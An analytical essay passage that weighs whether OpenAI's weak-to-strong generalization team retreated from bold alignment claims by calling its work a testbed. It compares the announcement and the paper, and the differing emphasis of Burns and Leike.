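A critic could argue that calling weak-to-strong generalization a testbed was a retreat, because it lets the team benefit from a bold claim while defending only a modest one. The team set itself a four-year goal, and Burns and colleagues said in OpenAI's announcement that they could now "directly tackle" a central challenge of aligning superhuman models. Statements this bold help a research programme attract attention, recruits and money. When critics point out that the method failed on the data most relevant to RLHF, its defenders can answer that it was only a proof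 of concept in an imperfect analogy. Nobody named a result that would count as failure, and a full test of the analogy needs superhuman models, which do not exist.

The opposing case is that the researchers disclosed the work's limitations prominently and without pressure from critics, which people who want to hide a failure don't usually do. They included the poor reward-model results among their main findings and showed them in a figure near the front of the paper. They also listed the main differences from the future problem, and in the introduction they called their methods proofs of concept.

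This evidence refutes the charge that OpenAI changed its story after a failure. It doesn't fully answer the complaint that making both claims let defenders choose which one to use. If that complaint is fair, the fault is an ambiguity that was there from the first day, so "retreat" is the wrong word for it and "clarification" is a poor one.

### Two descriptions from the start

The record better fits a third reading, that the team believed both descriptions and which one it emphasized depended on who was writing and for whom. Leike wrote mainly about how to use the technique, while Burns invited other researchers to experiment with the setup. If the testbed description had been a response to failure, the bold statements should have become rarer once the failure was public. Instead, two months later, Burns compared the work with the development of RLHF.

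The audience explains only part of the variation, because Burns made some of his boldest and most cautious statements in the same talk. He was boldest when trying to interest people in the work and most careful when reporting the experiments, and the announcement follows the same pattern.

A writer outside OpenAI, summarizing the paper online, calls it "a research testbed, not a solution" and praises the researchers for not overclaiming. Burns and colleagues never put it that way. They said that their current methods were not ready to use, but they still hoped that later ones would help to align superintelligence.

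The versions differed in emphasis, and they were not equally fair to their readers. Machine learning researchers who read the whole paper could see how far the reward models fell short, but someone who read only the first paragraph of the announcement would not have known about that failure.
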